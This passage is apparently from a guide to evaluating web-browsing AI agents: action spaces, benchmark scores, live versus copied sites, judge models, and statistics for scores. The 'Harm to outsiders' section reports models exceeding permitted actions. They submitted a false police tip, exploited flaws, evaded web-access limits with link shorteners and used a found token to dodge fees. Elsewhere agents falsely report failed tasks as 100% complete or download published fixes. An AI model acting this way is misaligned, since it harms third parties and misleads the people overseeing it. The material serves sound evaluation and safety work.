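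The last difficulty depends on the actions available. In WebArena's tree each element has a number, so a line might read "[1582] Add to Cart", and the agent clicks the button by writing "click [1582]". The agent is then picking from a list. If it has to give screen coordinates instead, a small error can make it click the wrong button. Some harnesses combine the two approaches by drawing numbered labels on the screenshot. In WebArena-Pro, the GenericAgent harness supplies both a labelled screenshot and the tree.

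The evaluator can also limit the observation to the visible part of the page. This keeps the observation short enough for models with a small context window, but the agent must scroll to see the rest of the page. If scrolling counts as an action, it uses up part of the step limit, which is 50 browser actions in WebArena-Pro.

Agents need further tools to handle audio and video, which 79 of the WebArena-Pro tasks depend on. One task is to say whether a video about Zener diodes shows any soldering. An agent answered correctly after requesting a transcript, which did not mention soldering, and then ten still frames, two of which showed a soldering iron. Kerboua and colleagues identified 43 tasks that an agent can't solve from titles, other text on the page or thumbnails, and tested models on them with and without the media tools. The tools raised the share of tasks solved from 14.0% to 48.8%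 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.3% to 30.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude passed six tasks whose content it had no way to see or hear, which suggests that it guessed some answers. A yes-or-no question like the one about soldering is easy to guess. Even with the tools, Claude passed only 3 of 20 audio tasks. A transcript leaves out how a song sounds, but this doesn't fully explain the low score, because Gemini received the sound directly and passed only two.

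Extra actions can also make a task too easy. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that made one Google search, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks without using the websites any further. It solved 22% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, but only about 3% of the hard ones. In their main tests, they started each agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google, so that the score would reflect navigation. Leaving search available makes sense when the goal is to measure whether an agent gets answers by any route.

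Even telling agents that they may give up changes the result. When Zhou and colleagues told their agents to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Without that instruction, its success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, but it recognised fewer of the impossible tasks.

### Where the scores stand

The best WebArena result in 2023 was GPT-4's 14.4%. The highest listed on Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena* is 71.2%, by ColorBrowserAgent in January 2026. Five computer science students, who tried one task from each of 170 templates, completed 78.2%. A careful person could score higher, since half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving something out. Still, WebArena no longer shows the large gap between agents and people that it became known for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 35–45% for the best agents,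 which is well out of date.

Scores on WebArena-Pro have risen even faster. An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro* reported Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best model, at 37.0% within 50 steps. In the November 2026 version, two agents reached 62.3%. The table below includes Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, which are harnesses built for programming. Kerboua and colleagues gave them tools for controlling a browser. GenericAgent is a research harness that uses the *ReAct* method.

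| Harness | Model | All tasks (%) | One application (%) | Several applications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3 | 67.2 | 52.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 55.2 |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7 | 59.8 | 46.9 |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with direct audio and video | 30.3 | 35.8 | 18.8 |
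| GenericAgent | Gemma4 31B | 30.3 | 38.2 | 13.5 |
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | 32.8 | 9.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in the table with two harnesses, and its scores are almost 18 points apart. The harness may not explain the whole gap, because the two set-ups also gave the model different access to audio and video. The jump from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 is even harder to interpret, because the model and the harness changed together. Kerboua and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to either one. The top scores are also close, with Kimi five tasks out of 300 behind the leaders.

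Every agent did worse when a task involved several applications, and the weaker ones lost most of their score. Gemma4 31B, for example, fell from 38.2% to 13.5%. Scores also varied by type of application. Codex completed 81.8% of communication tasks, such as sending messages, but 57.7% of travel tasks, the highest travel score of any agent.

These percentages don't measure how often an agent would succeed at ordinary office work. While building the benchmark, Kerboua and colleagues tried each candidate task on an AI agent and discarded those it solved at the first attempt. This leaves more room to measure improvement, but it makes the remaining set of tasks harder than the one people first wrote.

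The more expensive agents did not score higher. Codex and Claude Code tied, but a full run cost $166 with Codex and $386 with Claude Code. GenericAgent with Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $800 and scored far below both.

The results on the live benchmarks are older. By early 2025, the makers of some agents reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. When Xue and colleagues had people judge six agents on Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four completed about 30% each. One of those four was Browser Use, whose makers had reported one of the scores near 90%. Easier tasks and the search shortcut explain part of the difference, and errors by WebVoyager's judge model probably explain more.

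A group at Princeton University keeps a leaderboard for the same tasks, *Online Mind2Web*. The best entry is GPT-5 with a harness called SeeAct, which scored 42.3%, while another entry with GPT-5 scored 32.0%. The group has stopped adding new models, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### Copies or live sites

The main advantage of a copy is that the evaluator can run the same test again. In WebArena, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a script returns the sites to their starting point. How often the evaluator runs that script matters because, according to Kerboua and colleagues, WebArena and VisualWebArena keep their state from one task to the next. For example, one WebArena task asks when the user last bought shampoo. If an agent had bought shampoo by mistake in an earlier task, the true answer would no longer match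 the answer key. WebArena-Pro avoids this by starting each task with fresh copies of its applications, which also lets the evaluator run many tasks at the same time.

Live sites change without notice. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, which was about two years old, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated recorded solutions. They plan to replace expired tasks in Online-Mind2Web with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from 2025 and 2027 will come from partly different tasks and websites. An evaluator comparing two agents on live sites should therefore run them in the same week.

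Live sites offer more variety. WebArena has one shop, while Online-Mind2Web covers 136 popular sites, and Xue and colleagues note that the same goal can be easy on one site and hard on another. Agents on live sites also ran into unexpected pop-up windows, which a copied site includes only if its builders add them. These pop-ups were one reason the agents' failed attempts took more steps than their successful ones.

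It is less clear that live sites reveal different *kinds* of failure. On Online-Mind2Web, 57.7% of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as overlooking a price range or applying the wrong one. A copy of a shopping site can also test for these errors. Live pages also don't make the tasks realistic. WebVoyager uses live sites, but a language model wrote many of its tasks, and a single search was enough for half of the sample.

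Blocking distorts scores on live websites, many of which use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection of this kind, since an evaluator can't learn how well an agent navigates a site it can't enter. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the 61.3% success rate covers only sites that admit agents, and a user whose favourite shop blocks agents would see a lower rate. Copies of websites don't block agents, so they can't measure how much blocking lowers success.

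Copies of websites are the better default for comparing models or tracking progress, preferably copies of many applications that are reset before each task. A smaller test on live sites is worth adding to learn how an agent will do for its users, provided that someone checks the tasks shortly before the run.

### Harm to outsiders

An agent's mistakes on a live site affect whoever runs it, while a copied shop can be reset. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real systems. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on their own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged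 the real-world impact to be minimal.

The case most relevant to web benchmarks involved a sensitive form. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the relevant instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months later, and the police found it in their records, marked as spam.

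Better wording might have prevented this, but instructions are not reliable protection. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that in a separate incident, which Anthropic disclosed the same day, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. The live version of the chair task also depends on the agent stopping before it submits the order. If it doesn't stop, the evaluator has bought a chair, or a small business has to cancel the order.

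Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left the internet on while Claude Mythos 5 attacked a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests. That rate should not be applied to shopping or form-filling, because the model had been told to break into something and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

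A copied website protects outsiders only if it is cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Web benchmarks are vulnerable to the same mistake, since a copied forum or encyclopedia is full of links to real sites. Before the first run, the evaluator should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

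Limits on an agent's actions belong in the harness, which can refuse to send a form or contact an unapproved address whatever the model writes. Using live sites only for reading tasks, and copies for tasks that send, buy or change something, would have prevented the police tip but not everything in Anthropic's report. During a statistics project that required only reading, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to run database queries, avoiding the usual fee. Anthropic has since built blocking tools, which stopped all the cases it had disclosed when it tested them.

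## Deciding whether a web task was completed

When a web episode ends, the evaluator has a list of the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages it visited and often a written answer. On a copied site, the evaluator can also see what changed in the stored data. A checker is a program that compares the answer or the stored data with what the task required. A judge model reads the record of the episode and decides whether the task was completed, and human markers can do the same. All three methods sometimes pass a run that failed (a false pass) or fail a run that succeeded (a false fail), and these errors can be larger than the differences between agents.

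### One task marked three ways

In one WebArena task, the agent must use the administration pages of an online store to report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The correct counts are 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5.

The crudest checker searches the agent's answer for the expected text. If that text is "January: 12", an agent that writes "Jan: 12" fails, although its count is right. The checker can also pass a bad answer, because it doesn't check the rest of the answer. An agent that gave two counts for every month would pass if one of each pair was correct.

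If the task changes something on the site, the checker can check the stored data instead. For example, if the agent had to cancel an order, the checker would look up that order's status. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend that such a checker accept every end state that a successful agent could produce, so that unusual but valid results don't fail. They also recommend checking data that should not have changed, because a checker that looks only at the one order will pass an agent that also cancelled three others.

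WebJudge, the judge model that Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, starts by listing the task's requirements. For the order-count task, these would be successful orders only, a count for each month, and the right five months. It then describes every screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score high enough. Finally, it decides whether the task was completed, using the task description, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and the answers often contain invented claims. This makes it a poor fit for the order-count task. If the right report appeared on the screen and the agent then wrote 6 for April instead of 9, WebJudge could pass it. It could also fail a correct run if it discarded the screenshot that showed the report.

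A person can compare the agent's answer with the report on the screen and accept either "Jan" or "January". But a tired marker may overlook that the agent also counted cancelled orders, or may define a successful order differently from the task's author.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, gave their human markers a fixed order of evidence: the site's state, the screenshots, the result of each action, the agent's answer and, last, the agent's own notes, which could never override what the site showed. Two cases show why the order matters. In one, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, but wrote its closing command in an invalid format, and the run was recorded as an error. In the other, the agent had to produce a sales report for February. It entered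 the dates and stopped without running the report, so it had failed the task, although it had written in its notes that it had made substantial progress. In seven of 102 failed runs they examined, the agent had written that the task was 100% complete.

### What audits of checkers found

*WebArena Verified* is the most thorough repair of a web benchmark. Its developers reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions, corrected checkers that did not match their tasks, and replaced the text search with typed comparison. The agent now returns its answer in labelled fields, and the checker converts each value to a standard form before comparing it. In the order-count task, according to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, "Jan" and "January" both become "january", so an answer that mixes the two forms passes. For one baseline agent, the changes reduced false fails by about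 11%.

The agent also has to declare whether it was retrieving data, changing something or just navigating. This prevents agents from passing some retrieval tasks without reporting the data, which was possible because the original checker tested only whether they had reached the right page.

According to its abstract, *WebArena Verified* checks the stored state for tasks that change the site. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains that the released software does this indirectly, by inspecting the requests the browser sent to the site, including any form data, and the status codes returned. One documented check looks for a request for a sales report covering 1 to 28 February 2023. An agent that only typed the dates, like the one in the audit by Gan and colleagues, would rightly fail because it would not have sent that request.

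With recorded requests, an evaluator can re-mark an old run without restarting the site, and a new page layout does not break the checker. Layout changes are a serious problem for checkers that look for particular page elements. In OSWorld, a test of general computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

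Checking for a browser request tests how the agent acted as well as what it achieved. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent that acts through a programming interface instead of clicking in the browser. This agent can leave the site in the right state without producing the request that the checker expects. For some tasks, its developers therefore kept WebArena's original outcome checks and used only the corrected instructions from the repaired version. The repaired version suits browser agents best, and evaluators testing other kinds of agents should query the database directly.

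Gan and colleagues measured how many successes the older checkers still miss. They ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a selection from WebArena, and had people review every run that the checkers marked as a failure. The reviewers found 47 successes among these runs, between 9 and 14 in each set-up. Counting them raised the best score from 30.9% to 38.2%.

Some of the corrections also change the experiment's apparent results. In one pair of set-ups, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 with a limit of 25, which suggested that extra steps made it worse. After human review, the totals were 58 and 57, so checker errors had caused nearly all of the difference. The corrected scores are probably slightly too high, because nobody reviewed the passes and the audit could therefore only raise scores.

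AgentRewardBench (2025) covers more ground and has people mark successes as well as failures. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe it as 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, each marked by experts, who agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. Its main finding about checkers is that they undercount success. These are the results for WebArena, as Xue and colleagues report them:

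| Model | Success according to experts (%) | Success according to checkers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 |

The checkers missed a larger share of some models' successes than of others', which changed the ranking. Claude lost 24 points and Qwen only four, so Claude's lead over Qwen shrank from almost 22 points to about one, and Qwen overtook GPT-4o. This is probably because models phrase answers differently, and a strict text comparison rejects some phrasings more often than others. The checkers were also sometimes too lenient. On WebArena, the experts judged that about a fifth of the runs the checkers passed had failed.

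The experts may have been too lenient. Rosset and colleagues applied their own, stricter guidelines to 30 runs that the experts had marked as successes and rejected 8 of them. If the same share of Claude's successes on WebArena were rejected, its success rate would be about 40%. That is still well above the 30.8% from the checkers, so the checkers still seem to undercount successes, though by less than the table shows.

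### Passing without doing the task

Some checkers can pass an agent that has done nothing useful. Auditors test for this by running an agent that cannot do the tasks and seeing whether it passes any. Zhu and colleagues ran one that returned empty replies on the airline section of τ-bench, a customer service test. It scored 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the checker counted an unchanged database as success. WebArena had a milder version of the problem. On its impossible tasks, the judge model that marked some answers accepted an empty reply as a report that the task could not be done. Together with the loose text search, this inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

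Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into a checklist and applied it to ten well-known agent benchmarks. In seven, the verdict was not a reliable sign of success. The checklist also includes the reverse of the do-nothing test, which runs a scripted correct solution to confirm that it passes. Auditors using the checklist also look for odd patterns in trial runs. If capable agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if an agent passes only the hard tasks, it may have found a shortcut. The do-nothing agent takes very little effort to run, so published scores should almost always include its result.

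### How far to trust a judge model

Many published scores on live sites come from judge models, including Browser Use's WebVoyager score, which was higher than its score on Online-Mind2Web. To test such judges, Xue and colleagues had at least two people mark every run of their six agents, with a third to settle disagreements. WebVoyager's judging method agreed with people on 73.9% of runs with GPT-4o and 78.7% with the stronger o4-mini. Many of its errors were false passes, because it was given the agent's final answer and often accepted it as correct. WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from the human-marked rates by 3.8 points on average.

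Long runs are particularly hard to judge. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, too many for a model to examine properly at once, and the last screenshot alone leaves out most of the evidence. The verdicts from WebVoyager's method matched people's much less often as Operator's runs got longer, while WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

Rosset and colleagues tested both judges again, along with their own Universal Verifier. The verifier writes its criteria before it receives the run, so the agent's behaviour can't influence them, and it selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the basket. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent. One sample had 140 runs from the WebTailBench benchmark, and the other had 106 from Online-Mind2Web.

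| Judge | Sample | Agreement with people (%) | Failures it passed (%) | Successes it failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | WebTailBench | 67 | 45 | 24 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | Online-Mind2Web | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | WebTailBench | 72 | 22 | 33 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web | 64 | 40 | 12 |
| Universal Verifier | WebTailBench | 81 | 1 | 32 |
| Universal Verifier | Online-Mind2Web | 88 | 8 | 31 |

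WebVoyager's method counted about half of all failures as successes. With the error rates in the second row, an agent that actually succeeded 30% of the time would score 68%. The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failure, but it rejected nearly a third of the successes, so its scores are likely to be too low. On WebVoyager's own tasks, GPT-5's success rate was 90.6% according to the original judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier, and the true rate is probably between the two.

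Using a newer model as the judge changes the kind of errors more than the number. When Rosset and colleagues used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o in WebVoyager's method, the share of failed runs in the WebTailBench sample that were marked as successes fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs marked as failures rose from 24% to 44%. Overall agreement rose only from 67% to 70%. *Surfer 2* (2025) marks WebVoyager runs by a majority vote of three GPT-4o verdicts, each based on the last five screenshots. Voting reduces random variation, but if the decisive page appeared before those screenshots, none of the verdicts can take it into account.

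### Rules for human markers

People who mark tasks also need rules. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two annotators go through all 643 WebVoyager tasks. Their paper, *Emergence WebVoyager*, lists eleven problems with how researchers word, run and mark the tasks. One task asks the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, although the task's author only wanted the agent to find one. A marker who takes the wording literally will fail every agent that stops after finding a suitable hotel.

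The published scores also followed different rules. Browser Use reported 89% after removing 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them just difficult. People then rechecked only the runs that its automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown. This could raise the score but not lower it, because runs wrongly marked as passed were never corrected. Another company, Skyvern, changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe into a search for one with at least 4.5 stars.

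Emergence WebVoyager has 535 revised tasks, each with written criteria for success. Every task names the site the agent must use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. Dates are set relative to the day of the test, so a hotel search is always for about three weeks ahead. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent may retry only if something outside its control, such as an outage, caused the failure.

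Two researchers marked each run and agreed 95.9% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students marked phone tasks, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. Clear criteria evidently help markers agree, although two people who follow the same guideline can also make the same mistake.

Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. Its success rate varied from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The 18-point difference is not all due to marking, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks, such as looking up the 100-metre world record, with harder ones. OpenAI also did not say which tasks it had left out or how it marked the rest. The two numbers are therefore best read as results on different tests.

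Evaluators have to choose how to score a task when a CAPTCHA blocks the agent, and more careful marking can't settle that choice. The agent may have done nothing wrong, but the user still doesn't get what they asked for. Rosset and colleagues therefore give two verdicts, one on how well the agent carried out the task and one on whether a reasonable user would consider it done. For GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web, the rates were 64.9% on the first and 48.6% on the second. Anyone who reports only one of these rates should state which it is.

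People miss things even with good rules. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge runs on their own, then showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the annotators had overlooked failures. Some may instead have deferred to a confident explanation, so it is safer to collect human verdicts before anyone sees the automated judge's.

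### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, it is possible to work back to the true success rate. Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the share of successes that the judge passes and *f* the share of failures that it passes. Then:

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the judge is right on 85% of successes and 85% of failures, so that s = 0.85 and f = 0.15. An agent with a true rate of 40% gets 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 43%. An agent with a true rate of 90% gets 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%. The judge flatters the weak agent slightly and costs the strong one 12 points, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 35. Rearranging the formula undoes the error:

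p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the stronger agent, this gives (0.78 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 90%.

Overall agreement is not enough to make this correction, because it does not separate false passes from false fails. For example, if the agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and a judge agrees with people on 85 of them, the agent's score could be anywhere from 25%, if all 15 errors are false fails, to 55%, if they are all false passes.

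Two versions of an automatic judge can agree with people about equally often and still produce quite different success rates. On Online-Mind2Web, human judges found that Operator succeeded in 61.3% of runs. WebJudge agreed with them on 81.8% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 83.7% when it used o4-mini, but the success rates it produced were 71.8% and 58.3%. Xue and colleagues published both the agreement and the success rates, so the false passes and false fails can be calculated separately. With GPT-4o, about 14% of all runs were false passes and 4% were false fails. With o4-mini, the figures were about 7% and 10%.

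Agreement also depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the Online-Mind2Web sample in the table above, human raters marked only about one run in six as successful. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with them more than 80% of the time, compared with 64% for WebJudge. With the same error rates, WebJudge would reach 85% agreement on an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten.

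The error rates may not carry over from one agent to another. By Xue and colleagues' figures, WebJudge with o4-mini marked about 25% of the SeeAct agent's successful runs as failures, compared with 16% of Operator's. Applying one agent's error rates to another can even produce an impossible result. The Universal Verifier passed 71.0% of GPT-5's runs on WebVoyager. Correcting this with the verifier's error rates for Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web gives an estimated success rate of (0.71 − 0.08) / (0.69 − 0.08), or 103%. Fara-7B's runs may have been harder to judge, and the estimate of how often the verifier missed successes came from fewer than twenty successful runs.

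An evaluator who relies on a judge model should therefore have people mark some of the runs from the agent under test, including both passes and fails. *CUA-Universe* (2026), a set of computer tasks in 16 applications, used three annotators who could not see the judge's scores. They marked 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. Of these, 475 of the accepted runs and 25 of the rejected ones were full successes. If that judge passed 60% of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate would be 0.60 × 475/480 + 0.40 × 25/480, or about 61.5%. Few evaluators can collect 960 human verdicts, but even a smaller sample of passes and fails would show whether a judge is mainly too lenient or too strict.

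## Repeating runs and reporting scores

An agent that completed 180 of 300 tasks has a success rate of 60%. A different set of 300 tasks would have given a somewhat different rate, and so would a second run on the same tasks. Anyone comparing that 60% with another agent's score needs to know how much it could vary between task sets and between runs, and which model, harness and limits produced it.

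### The interval around a success rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate p on n tasks is then:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an agent succeeds on 60% of 300 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300) = 0.028. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.055, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.5% to 65.5%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh tasks from the same pool, about 95% of such intervals would contain the agent's true success rate. The interval does not account for errors by the checker or judge model, and adding tasks does not reduce those errors.

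Another agent that scores 65% on 300 tasks is not clearly better. Its score is about as uncertain, and the two uncertainties combine, so the difference is 5 points plus or minus 7.7. The second agent could be almost 13 points better or almost 3 points worse.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the formula understates the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks. In the extreme case, when an agent completes 20 out of 20 tasks, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives 84% to 100%.

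The formula also goes wrong when tasks resemble each other. WorkArena has 19,912 variants of only 33 templates, and an agent that can't fill in one version of a form will probably fail the others. If all the variants of a template passed or failed together, a 60% score would be uncertain by about 17 points, the same as with 33 tasks, but the formula would give 0.7 points. Miller's correction accounts for how strongly results within a group are correlated. On one reading test, it tripled the standard error (the square root in the formula).

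### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose the agents with 60% and 65% attempted the same 300 tasks and had the same outcome on 265 of them. On the other 35, the rival alone succeeded 25 times and the weaker agent alone 10 times. The interval for the difference d now depends on the share of tasks, q, on which they disagreed:

d ± 1.96 × √((q − d²) / n)

With q = 35/300, the difference is 5 points plus or minus 3.8, so the rival is better after all. The scores are the same, but the comparison is more sensitive because some tasks are easy for both agents and others are hard for both. An unusually hard selection therefore lowers both scores without affecting the difference much. If the agents had disagreed on 105 tasks, 60 in the rival's favour and 45 against, the margin would be 6.7 points and the result would be unclear again.

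McNemar's test, which Liu and Han used to compare single runs of two harnesses, uses only the tasks that one run passed and the other failed. If the agents were equally good, a split of those tasks as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur less than 2% of the time. Liu and Han estimate that with 445 tasks, such a comparison detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. The test requires the outcome of every task, so evaluators should publish those outcomes as well as the total.

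### Running the same tasks again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 episodes in all. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Small random differences early in an episode can decide its outcome. In two runs of one task, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

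Both runs used a temperature of 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause differences between runs. Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. One model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, without reducing the variation between runs.

The spread can be much larger on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense claim task and 0.10 in another. On a small benchmark, such differences also affect the total score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points. This was a difference of only 4 tasks out of 15, and another model's score moved by 2 tasks when it was rerun with no changes.

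Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply to a fixed set of tasks. Rerunning those tasks tests whether the agent would earn the same score on them again, but not how it would do on others. In Miller's example, where the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, four runs per task narrow the confidence interval by about 30% compared with one run, and no number of runs narrows it by more than about 42%. The evaluator has to average each task's runs before calculating the interval, because treating four runs of 300 tasks as 1,200 independent results would make it too narrow.

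### Succeeding once or every time

With several runs per task, an evaluator can report two further figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. For independent runs that each succeed 80% of the time, three tries give:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

pass^3 = 0.8³ = 51.2%

Pass@k suits work in which someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as code with reliable tests. It is misleading for a task like ordering a chair, because a later correct order does not undo an earlier wrong one. Pass^k suits a service that handles the same kind of request repeatedly, where every failure reaches a customer. Someone who will give the agent a task only once needs just pass@1, the ordinary success rate averaged over runs.

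An average success rate isn't enough to work out either figure, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others scores 80% on both pass@3 and pass^3. Real agents are consistent on some tasks and not on others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

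*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. Its pass^20, the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs, was 47.5%. It would have been about 0.03% if every task had carried the same 66.5% chance of success. Kimi K3 was 9 points behind on single runs, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

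The usual estimate therefore starts with each task. If an agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs on one task, its pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%, and its pass@3 is 100%. If it succeeds in one of five runs on another task, its pass^3 is 0% and its pass@3 is 60%. Averaged over the two tasks, its pass@1 is 50%, its pass^3 is 20% and its pass@3 is 80%. If every run had instead had an independent 50% chance of success, the expected pass^3 would be 12.5% and the expected pass@3 would be 87.5%.

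*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both estimates assume earlier attempts don't change the environment for later ones. If the first attempt cancels an order, the second may find nothing left to cancel, so the evaluator has to reset the environment between attempts as well as between tasks.

### What to report with the score

An evaluation report should give the model's exact version, the provider, the dates of the runs and any reasoning setting, because a product name alone does not identify which model was tested. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers may serve versions compressed to different degrees.

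*Harness and limits.* Popular harnesses get more than two new versions a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite, so the harness's version number matters too. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require reporting it, together with the versions of the environment and the tasks. Prompts, tools, memory and limits on steps, tokens and time also belong in the report, as does internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs, which had web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs.

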